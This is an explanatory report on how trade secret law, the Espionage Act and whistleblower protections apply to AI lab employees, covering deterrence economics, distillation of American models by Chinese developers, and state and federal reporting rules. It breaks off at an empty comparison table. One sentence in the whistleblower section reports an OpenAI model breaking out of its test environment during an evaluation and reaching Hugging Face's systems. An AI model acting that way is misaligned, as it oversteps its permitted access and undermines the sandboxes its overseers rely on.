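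A narrower rule would avoid much of this trouble. The 2009 order already allows officials to classify specific results with an obvious military use, when a lab produces them for the government or agrees to hand them over, and to leave general training methods to the company that developed them. Congress could also follow Taiwan's approach by listing a few kinds of AI technology and increasing the penalty for taking them abroad. An engineer who stole listed weights from a lab for a foreign start-up would then face a more serious charge, but a professor who discovered the lab's training method on their own could still publish it.

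## Which deters an AI researcher more, trade secret law or the Espionage Act?

The Espionage Act usually brings longer prison sentences than trade secret law, but the government charges very few people who leak to the press and seldom prosecutes trade secret thieves. Counting those who are never charged, an AI researcher who commits either crime probably risks only days or weeks in prison on average. The researcher is more likely to lose their job, equity and reputation, if anyone finds out. If two disclosures are equally easy to trace, the Espionage Act is the stronger threat. Neither law does much to deter a researcher from explaining an idea over dinner, and it is hard to use either against a Chinese company that trains its models on an American model's answers.

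### The expected penalty

The usual way to compare two threats comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. What they can expect is:

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the gain, which can be money or satisfaction, p is the chance of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. U measures how much the person values each outcome. The person gets the gain either way, but with probability p also suffers the punishment. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this reduces to Y − pf, so the expected penalty is probability times severity.

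Suppose an engineer who copies a lab's files has a 10% chance of conviction and would spend a year in prison, while an analyst who leaks a classified report would spend five years there. The prison terms are close to those of Ding and Reality Winner, but the 10% is invented. The engineer's expected penalty is about 37 days in prison. The analyst's is the same if the chance of conviction is 2%, and greater if the chance is higher. If investigators could identify only one leaker in 20, prosecutors would have to convict two in five of those identified to reach 2%.

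A conviction also ruins careers, however short the sentence, and the more someone dreads the conviction itself, the less the extra years in prison matter. Suppose the engineer and the analyst both think a conviction would be as bad as three years in prison. The engineer then stands to lose the equivalent of four years and the analyst eight, so the analyst's punishment is only twice as heavy, and the two threats are equal at 5% instead of 2%.

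Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. In Becker's model, a person who dislikes risk responds more to a longer sentence than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of a person who enjoys risk. Becker also points out that prison generally costs people more if they could earn more outside it. A year in prison would therefore be very expensive for an AI researcher.

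Research on ordinary crime suggests that catching few people and punishing them harshly is a poor deterrent. A government that follows this model might still be tempted to do it, because long sentences look cheaper than more investigators, and the United States treats leaks in roughly this way. *Deterrence*, a 2013 review of the evidence by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that studies of changes in police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest one. Nagin refines this conclusion in a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, which finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

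The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes Nagin's work for policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. It adds that harsher laws fail to deter partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

These findings may not fully apply to AI researchers, who are not typical offenders. An engineer can quickly look up the penalty for theft of trade secrets, but the statutory maximum of ten years per count is a poor guide to the sentences judges impose. An engineer who reads only the statute may therefore be more frightened than one who knows the case law.

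### What a researcher stands to gain and lose

An engineer who takes a secret to a rival lab risks losing the gains from the new job as well as going to prison. Suppose the lab offers a job worth $2 million more than the engineer's next best option. Taking the job is lawful. Bringing along a secret would help the engineer succeed there and earn another $500,000, but if anyone discovers this, the engineer loses the $2 million. One discovery in five also leads to a year in prison, which the engineer would pay $1 million to avoid. These numbers and the chances of discovery in the table are all invented.

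| | Copies the files | Carries the secret in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 50% | 10% |
| Expected loss of job, equity and reputation | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of prison | 10% | 2% |
| Expected cost of prison | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Total expected loss | $1,100,000 | $220,000 |
| Gain from the secret | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A researcher can expect to lose by copying the files but gain by using the memorized secret. Prison accounts for only a small part of the expected loss in both columns.

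Suppose Congress wants to deter the engineer who relies on memory. Raising the sentence from one year to five would increase the expected loss from $220,000 to $300,000. Doubling the chance of discovery to 20% would increase it to $440,000, because an engineer who is caught loses the job as well as risking prison. Neither change would quite deter this engineer, but the second adds far more to the expected loss. This may help to explain Nagin's finding, since getting caught brings penalties beyond those a court imposes.

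The high pay at AI labs probably deters theft for the same reason. An engineer whose skill is worth millions has little need for stolen files and a lot to lose by taking them. Ding's incentives were different because his start-up's appeal to investors depended on what he knew about Google's machines.

Someone who leaks on principle is also hard to fit into the table. Becker's formula allows for satisfaction as well as money, but a researcher who believes a leak will prevent a disaster may value it above any salary. A longer prison sentence would deter that researcher only if it were very long and fairly certain.

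### How often companies catch a thief

No one has a good count of how many thefts companies discover or report. The known cases suggest that labs are much better at reconstructing a theft than at noticing one. Google's logs recorded what Levandowski and Ding copied, but the company examined those logs only after a wave of resignations in one case and an outside tip in the other. Waymo found its first evidence against Uber in a misdirected email, and Apple found messages on laptops that former employees had used. Because these are the cases that came to light, companies are probably even worse at noticing thefts on average.

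Once companies are suspicious, they mostly pursue people they know. In *Trade Secrets, Non-Competes, and Mobility of Engineers and Scientists*, Png (2012) cites research showing that a current or former employee was involved in more than 75% of trade secret cases in state courts and over half of those in federal courts. Companies can also act quickly, as xAI did when it got an order against Li within days of suing him. Criminal charges can take much longer. Levandowski was indicted more than three years after his download.

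The chance of prison must be well below the 10% in the example. Between 1996 and 2020, federal prosecutors charged about 11 people a year under the Economic Espionage Act. If those 11 were a tenth of all trade secret thieves, only about 110 people a year would be stealing secrets across American industry. The real number of thieves is surely higher, given how many civil suits companies file. If it were 1,000, a thief's chance of facing charges would be about 1%.

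### How often the government charges a leaker

The figures for classified leaks are better. An agency that believes someone has unlawfully disclosed its classified information can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to investigate. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the number of referrals for each year from 2009 to 2015, and they ranged from 18 to 55. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021) added later years, including a rise from 38 in 2016 to 120 in 2017.

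| | 2009–2016 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak referrals | 316 | 334 |
| People prosecuted for leaking to the press | About 8 | 8 |
| Prosecutions per 100 referrals | About 2.5 | 2.4 |

Prosecutors therefore charged about one person for every 40 referrals under both presidents. This rate is rough because a case can begin under one administration and reach court under the next. The true chance of prosecution for a leak is lower, because agencies don't notice every leak and may not report all the ones they do notice.

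In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), a study of how the US government handles leaks, Columbia law professor David Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act. The Justice Department investigated only about 15% of the leaks that agencies referred to it. Among leaks that agencies had referred or officials had otherwise documented publicly, Pozen put the historical indictment rate below 0.3%, and he thought the rate for all leaks was probably far closer to zero.

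Leakers rarely seem to have lost their jobs either. Pozen cites a government audit of 68 leak investigations the Defense Department conducted from 1975 to 1982. The auditors found no sign that the department had removed anyone from a position of trust. A lab can dismiss an employee on much weaker evidence than a criminal court requires, so a researcher may be more likely to be punished for a leak than many officials are.

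One explanation is that leaks are hard to trace. A former senior FBI official told The Intercept that so many people have often had access to the information that investigators can't narrow down the suspects. The official also said that the FBI hates the bad press these cases bring, and that prosecutors want to go to trial only when they have someone "dead to rights". The journalist who received the leak knows the source, but when Pozen wrote, Justice Department rules let prosecutors subpoena journalists only as a last resort, and only with the attorney general's approval.

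Pozen doesn't think these difficulties fully explain why there are so few cases. He argues that the government could stop many more leaks but tolerates them because they are useful to the people in charge. A White House adviser might leak a secret to a reporter to test public reaction to a new policy. So many other officials leak without permission that readers cannot tell which disclosures the president wanted. Pozen calls disclosures in the gray area between authorized and unauthorized "pleaks", a blend of "plants" and "leaks". Tolerating leaks also reassures Congress and the press that the government cannot hide everything. Officials limit leaks through informal sanctions instead of prosecution.

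In a reply, the political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) argues that people underestimate the legal and technological obstacles to stopping leaks, and that public opinion makes elected leaders reluctant to be too harsh.

The later figures partly support Sagar. The Trump administration publicly denounced leakers, the FBI set up a special unit to investigate them, and agencies roughly doubled their referrals per year. Prosecutions per year also roughly doubled, so a reported leak was no more likely to lead to charges than before. If tolerance had been the main obstacle, a government so hostile to leaks should have charged people in a larger share of the reported cases. But senior officials in that administration also leaked, and they may have preferred not to look too hard for the source of every story.

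These averages probably understate the risk of prosecution for an AI researcher with a security clearance. Pozen found that senior officials do much of the leaking, while most civil servants have little to gain from it and much to lose. An engineer on a classified project is in the same position as those civil servants. Presidential advisers don't need to leak a model's weights to win a policy argument, so the government has less reason to tolerate such a leak. The figures also exclude espionage for foreign states, which the government prosecutes much more readily.

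With those reservations, a 1% chance of a one-year sentence for stealing trade secrets is an expected penalty of about four days. A leaker who would get five years faces an expected penalty of five to six days at Pozen's 0.3% rate, or about six and a half weeks at the rate per referral. On these figures, the Espionage Act carries the larger expected penalty, though only slightly at the lower rate. If there are only 200 trade secret thieves a year instead of 1,000, the expected penalty for trade secret theft exceeds the lower figure for leaks.

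### What studies of trade secret law have found

Economists have studied whether stronger trade secret law changes how companies and engineers behave. Because American states changed their laws in different years, most of them compare what happened in a state after it changed its law with what happened over the same period in states that did not.

Ivan Png, an economist at the National University of Singapore, scored each state's trade secret law from 0 to 1, with higher scores for laws that favored the secret's owner. He based the score on six points, including whether merely acquiring a secret counts as misappropriation and how much a court can award in punitive damages. California's adoption of the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* raised its score by 0.417. Png found that an increase of this size was associated with 0.4% lower mobility among engineers and scientists with postgraduate degrees.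 He found no significant change for those with only a bachelor's degree. In states that fully enforced non-compete agreements, the effect on postgraduates disappeared, perhaps because those agreements already limited their mobility.

An effect of 0.4% is small, and the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a court block a new job without evidence of theft, seems to matter more. Png and Samila, in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, found that mobility among engineers and scientists was 15% higher where courts had rejected the doctrine. This is not surprising, because a new job is much harder to hide from a former employer than stolen files are.

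The doctrine does not seem to encourage innovation in return. Hsu (2018) compared inventors in states that adopted it with inventors elsewhere and found that it harmed innovation as measured by their patents, possibly because inventors who cannot easily leave have less incentive to impress other employers. ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets* described a study by Bharadwaj Kannan and colleagues that used more than 106,000 annual observations of companies. After a state adopted the doctrine, companies invested about 3.5% more in equipment but did not spend significantly more on research and development. Younger workers' pay was higher at first but then grew more slowly.

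State trade secret statutes seem to have worked better for companies. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that state adoption of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act between 1979 and 1998 was associated with 3.2% more research and development spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Makers of soap and industrial machinery showed no significant change. *Trade secrets protection and employment of public firms* (2025) found 5.1% higher employment at publicly traded companies.

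Companies also seem to rely more on secrecy when the law protects it better. According to *Secrecy and Patents*, manufacturers obtained 38.6% fewer patents where the uniform act applied to their research. Hussinger found in *Did the defend trade secrets act spur the reliance on trade secrets?* that more companies declared trade secrets after the federal act of 2016. These companies evidently valued the law's protection, but that is weak evidence that their employees stole less.

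None of these studies measures theft. If fewer engineers change jobs after a state strengthens its law, some of those who stay may have been deterred from stealing, but others may be honest people who fear a lawsuit. The number of lawsuits isn't a good measure of theft either. *Can You Keep a Secret?* found that companies filed fewer trade secret claims in the long run after states banned non-competes, even though more people changed jobs. Fewer claims could mean that employees stole less or that their former employers noticed less of the theft, so the finding is only partly reassuring for California, where AI engineers change jobs often.

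The studies are even less useful for predicting leaks. A leaker does not have to change jobs, and a newspaper story does not appear in data on patents or research spending. Economists also cannot study the Espionage Act in the same way, because it applies in every state, leaving no unaffected states for comparison.

### People whom neither threat reaches

The threat of prison does little to deter someone who is already abroad and has no plans to return. American prosecutors can charge an engineer in Shanghai, but they cannot try him if China will not hand him over. When the chance of punishment is near zero, the length of the sentence hardly matters. People who travel are still at risk, such as Xu Yanjun, whom Belgium extradited. A researcher who is thinking of leaving the country for good can also avoid trial by leaving before anyone checks the logs.

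Foreign hackers are even harder to deter. Those who work for an intelligence service have their government's protection and may win a promotion for stealing a model's weights. They also have no job at the lab to lose, which is the largest deterrent for the engineer. Sanctions can hurt a company that uses what they steal, but the lab has to rely mainly on its own security to stop the hackers.

Knowledge that people carry in their heads is hard to protect for a different reason. A conversation leaves no download record for the lab to find, and the only witness may be a new colleague who benefits from it. A person with a security clearance must keep classified information secret even after leaving the job, but that duty doesn't make a leak in conversation more likely to be detected.

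### Why misappropriation by distillation is hard to prove

Distillation (training a model on another model's answers) involves no leaker or disloyal employee to deter, and the companies US officials accuse of it are in China.

To win a trade secret suit, a lab would first have to show that the rival took a secret, even though the lab sells its model's answers to anyone with a subscription. It would then have to show that the rival used improper means, such as false accounts. The last and perhaps hardest step would be to connect the answers the rival collected to what the rival's own model can do, which 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026) points out is difficult.

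Suppose a new Chinese model solves programming problems in much the same way as Claude. Its developer may have bought thousands of Claude accounts and trained on the answers, or it may have used its own methods or learned from Claude answers that users had posted online. The model's weights do not record where each ability came from. Anthropic's logs could show that a group of accounts asked suspicious questions, but not who later trained a model on the answers.

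The rival may not need its own accounts if it can buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that these purchases remain a harder problem. A developer that buys from a broker may never have agreed to the lab's terms of use. The lab would have to prove that the developer knew or should have known that the broker had obtained the conversations improperly.

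The Espionage Act would help even less. Courts require defense information to be closely held, and a chatbot's answers to paying customers are not.

### The US response to distillation in 2026

The American government has mainly sought remedies outside the courts. In a memo, the White House described foreign distillation as a national security threat and judged both the main federal hacking law and the Defend Trade Secrets Act inadequate against it, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The White House also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, The Next Web reported.

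In July, Anthropic called for tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were catching up quickly through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The release that month of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, made the debate more urgent. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate "into a single news cycle".

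The most detailed accusation came in September, in *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They said that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the companies had hidden where their questions came from by using cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

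China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the practice as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common. The agencies call distillation legitimate and useful, but they object to its scale and the deception involved.

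The agencies recommended that American labs immediately detect suspicious accounts and behavior, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering the answers reduces the gain in Becker's formula, because a rival that trains on them gets a worse model for its money, but it does not make punishment more likely or more severe. An honest customer whose heavy use looks suspicious could also get bad answers.

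Anthropic introduced its own countermeasures in October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that one stops users from editing a conversation's history, since such edits can be used to extract Claude's reasoning. As of mid-October, the government had not put the accused developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations.

Congress has been slower. A House committee has approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would expose foreign distillers to export controls and sanctions. Critics cited by 何 object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and can change at will. They would prefer that it require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against every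 company it accuses, because the bill might otherwise let officials rely on what AI companies tell them. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen 2026) still urged the government to pass the model theft bill and put Chinese labs on the Entity List.

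## Can an employee lawfully reveal a secret to expose a danger?

An employee of a private AI lab can lawfully give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law. This federal immunity does not apply if the danger involves no violation of law, and she has very little protection if she goes to a newspaper. An employee with classified information can take it to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but commits a crime if she gives it to a journalist.

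Suppose a safety engineer finds that an unreleased model can significantly help a novice make a nerve agent. Her managers shelve the test report and release the model anyway. The report describes how the lab trained and tested the model, so at least part of it is probably a trade secret. She could disclose it to a regulator, a lawyer, Congress, a journalist or the public.

### What the federal immunity covers

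In 2016, Congress added an immunity for whistleblowers to the same chapter of federal law that makes trade secret theft a crime. Under section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, the engineer is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law if she meets two conditions:

1. She discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
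2. Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She can therefore take the report to a regulator, even if she turns out to be wrong about the violation. She can also show it to a lawyer first, which is usually sensible. The statute doesn't define "government official", but a senator or a committee investigator probably counts. A journalist doesn't count, and posting the report online is not a disclosure in confidence. If she sues the lab for retaliating against her, she can use the secret in court as long as she files it under seal.

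The immunity protects her from trade secret claims, but it does not stop the lab from firing her and does not mention claims for breach of contract. It also does not excuse unlawful access, so she could still be liable for using a colleague's password to get the report. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer cited the immunity in asking a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the company's trade secret claim. The judge refused because nothing yet established what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. An employee may therefore have to pay to defend a lawsuit even if the immunity eventually defeats it.

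Employers must also include notice of this immunity in confidentiality agreements with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from the person who signed. This penalty is mild because it matters only if the employer sues, and it provides no remedy for an engineer who stays silent because nobody told her about the immunity.

### A danger that breaks no law

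Releasing a model that helps people make nerve agents may be legal, because Congress has not set a limit on how dangerous a commercial model can be. If the engineer sends the test report to a federal official only because the result frightens her, she is not reporting a suspected violation of the law, and the lab can sue her. Her lawyer would therefore look for a law the lab may have broken. For example, if the lab had told customers that the model passed all its safety tests, she could report that she suspects it of deceiving consumers.

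*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a real case in which this gap could have mattered. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Federal protections for private workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of violations.

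### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows the gap partly by making some concealment illegal. Developers must publish a report on a new model before releasing it, and the largest may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If the lab's published report was misleading about the risk because it left out the nerve agent test, the engineer would have a violation to report, and the federal immunity should apply too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation of the act to the authorities and still be protected by California's general whistleblower law.

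SB 53 also prohibits retaliation for reporting some dangers that break no law, but only if the employee is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly includes the safety engineer, but it might not include a programmer who stumbles on the report. It does not include contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangers. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

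The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk," which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including expert-level help with a chemical weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an engineer who learned that a model could help criminals shut down hospitals would not be reporting a catastrophic risk, even if more than 50 patients could die.

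If the engineer qualifies, she can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI notes that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress, and that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report each month on what they are doing about it, and inform the board every quarter.

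Labs may not enforce any contract or policy that prevents these disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But SB 53 does not change the federal immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. A lab could keep the engineer on staff but still sue her for giving its trade secret to an official, although a California court might treat that lawsuit as retaliation.

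The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the engineer would be a greater risk to the lab. She could win damages and attorney's fees, and once she showed that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect workers nationwide, including contractors and former employees, from retaliation for reporting a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a manager. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover the attack on hospitals as well as the nerve agent. Someone who won a retaliation case would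 get their job back with double back pay. A lab could not make employees waive these rights or take retaliation disputes to private arbitration.

The bill would also protect anyone who reports a security lapse that could let a thief or a foreign government acquire advanced AI technology, such as an engineer who warns that her lab is guarding its model weights badly.

The bill protects only "lawful" acts of providing information, and it does not amend section 1833(b). If the engineer gave a senator a trade secret about a danger that broke no law, the lab could argue that the disclosure was not lawful, so the bill did not protect it. She would be safer describing the danger and leaving out the technical details.

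Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter. That month, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

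The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would protect the engineer less. It would prohibit retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also suspend state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years, and SB 53 is among the laws it would affect most. The engineer could lose her California protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law and get no federal equivalent. In a December coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported Grassley's bill but opposed offering whistleblower protections in exchange for a ban on state laws.

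### Europe

Unlike American law, European Union law gives the engineer a protected way to go public about a violation of the AI Act. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered such violations since August 2, 2026, would protect her if she had first reported the violation to the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action, usually within three months. It would also protect her if she went public at once, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the violation posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

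The directive makes it lawful to disclose a trade secret under these conditions if doing so is necessary to reveal the violation. Shelving the test could well be a violation, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the directive mainly helps people who work for a lab in Europe. If the engineer worked in San Francisco, the lab could sue her there under American law.

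### How people have used these protections

Few public cases show how well the new laws work. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California court, saying it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks of its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. That January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

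Confidential reports to the authorities could be more common than these lawsuits suggest. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports the office has received. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

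### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

These laws followed a dispute in 2024 about whether OpenAI's former employees could criticize it at all. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to a passage from her article quoted by the software developer Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

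This was a stronger restraint than trade secret law. A former employee could lose the equity for calling OpenAI reckless, even though that reveals no secret. The restraint was also easier to enforce, because the company would not have to prove misappropriation in court.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Gizmodo then reported that leaked documents showed he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them, and removed the ban from its exit papers.

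On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, six of them anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies that might be ignoring the danger, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

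- stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop punishing it by withholding vested equity;
- provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

The last request was the most controversial, because a company that agreed to it would be letting its employees decide when the other processes had failed. But it covered less than it might seem. William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions (Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). The engineer would not need to explain how to train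 the model in order to tell a journalist that her managers had shelved a failed nerve agent test. She would probably break her confidentiality agreement, but the lab would struggle to show that she had revealed a trade secret.

That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Insiders said the agreements seemed to require employees to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to speak to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

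OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, the first AI company to do so, and expanded it in January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group founded in Berlin, judged the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. The policy invites reports of serious health or safety risks as well as violations of law. Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its own rules for managing dangerous models. It has said that other policies cover the rest, but these were not yet public when AIWI reviewed it. One company responded to AIWI's campaign for openness with a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reported.

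Companies have therefore made much progress on the first two requests, partly because SB 53 now requires the largest ones to have an anonymous internal channel. American law still has nothing like the fourth, but the EU's rule on going public is close to it.

### The same choices with classified information

Now suppose the lab adapted the model for an intelligence agency, the test result is classified, and the engineer has a security clearance. She could not use New York's portal or call California's attorney general, because neither state has the agency's permission to receive the information. The immunity in section 1833(b) would not help her, since it covers only claims under trade secret law.

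Instead, she can go to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Under a law from 1998, employees and contractors can report an "urgent concern", which includes a serious problem in an intelligence activity but not a disagreement about policy. The procedure works as follows:

1. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible.
2. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate.
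3. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, the engineer can contact the committees herself. She must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions on how to handle the secrets.

In 2019, an intelligence officer used this procedure to report President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress because Justice Department lawyers thought it did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and its contents later helped lead to the president's first impeachment. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

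The engineer can hire any lawyer, but she can discuss the classified details only with one who has a clearance and the agency's permission to hear them. Until she finds one, she has to ask for advice without saying what the danger is.

Federal law forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who report through approved channels, and since 2018 it has protected contractors too. Unlike the immunity for trade secrets, this protection covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. But the engineer normally can't enforce it in court. She must complain to an inspector general, and can then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, which can only recommend a remedy to the agency. If she loses her clearance, she also loses any job that requires one. Judges have generally refused to review the merits of clearance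 decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), complained to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional investigators about waste and threats to privacy in a surveillance program. He later spoke to a reporter from the *Baltimore Sun*. In 2010, prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including illegally keeping defense information. They dropped all ten shortly before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to misdemeanor computer misuse. By the time he was sentenced to a year's probation, he had lost his career.

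If the engineer gives the test result to a journalist or posts it online, she risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, even if her motive is good.

### Is this strictness justified?

One argument against a legal defense for well-meaning leakers is that an employee may not know enough to judge the harm a leak would do. An engineer may understand an AI model but not know that a test of it relied on information from a foreign scientist who is secretly helping a government agency. If she publishes the test report and the scientist dies as a result, no later correction can undo the harm. Millions of people have security clearances, and if each could decide what to publish, the most reckless person who knew a secret could expose it. The defense might also force the government to reveal more secrets at trial to prove that the leak did harm.

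Publishing details about a dangerous AI model can also spread the danger. A full account of how the model helped a novice make a nerve agent would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. This is true of a private lab's report as well, and it is a good reason to send the details to an official rather than a newspaper.

The argument against limiting employees to official channels is that those channels lead to people who may have approved the problem. In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists showing that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The congressional intelligence committees already knew about the program, and a secret court had repeatedly authorized it, so a complaint to either would have given them no new information. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the program, and Congress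 ended it that year.

Snowden also took a vast number of documents unrelated to Americans' privacy, which supports the government's fear of letting individuals decide what to disclose. His case is therefore a poor argument for excusing every leak by a well-meaning employee, but a much better one for excusing a limited disclosure about an unlawful program after official channels have failed.

Canada has a similar defense, which lets people bound to secrecy avoid conviction if they reveal a crime by someone acting for the government and the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. They must have tried official channels first, unless someone's life or safety was at stake. A similar rule in the United States would keep the penalties for selling secrets or publishing whole archives, and it would give agencies a reason to answer complaints promptly. But it would not help the engineer unless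 the agency had committed a crime. Even the EU's directive does not change national rules on classified information.

### The five routes compared

The table shows the engineer's position under American law.

| Route | A private lab's trade secret | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
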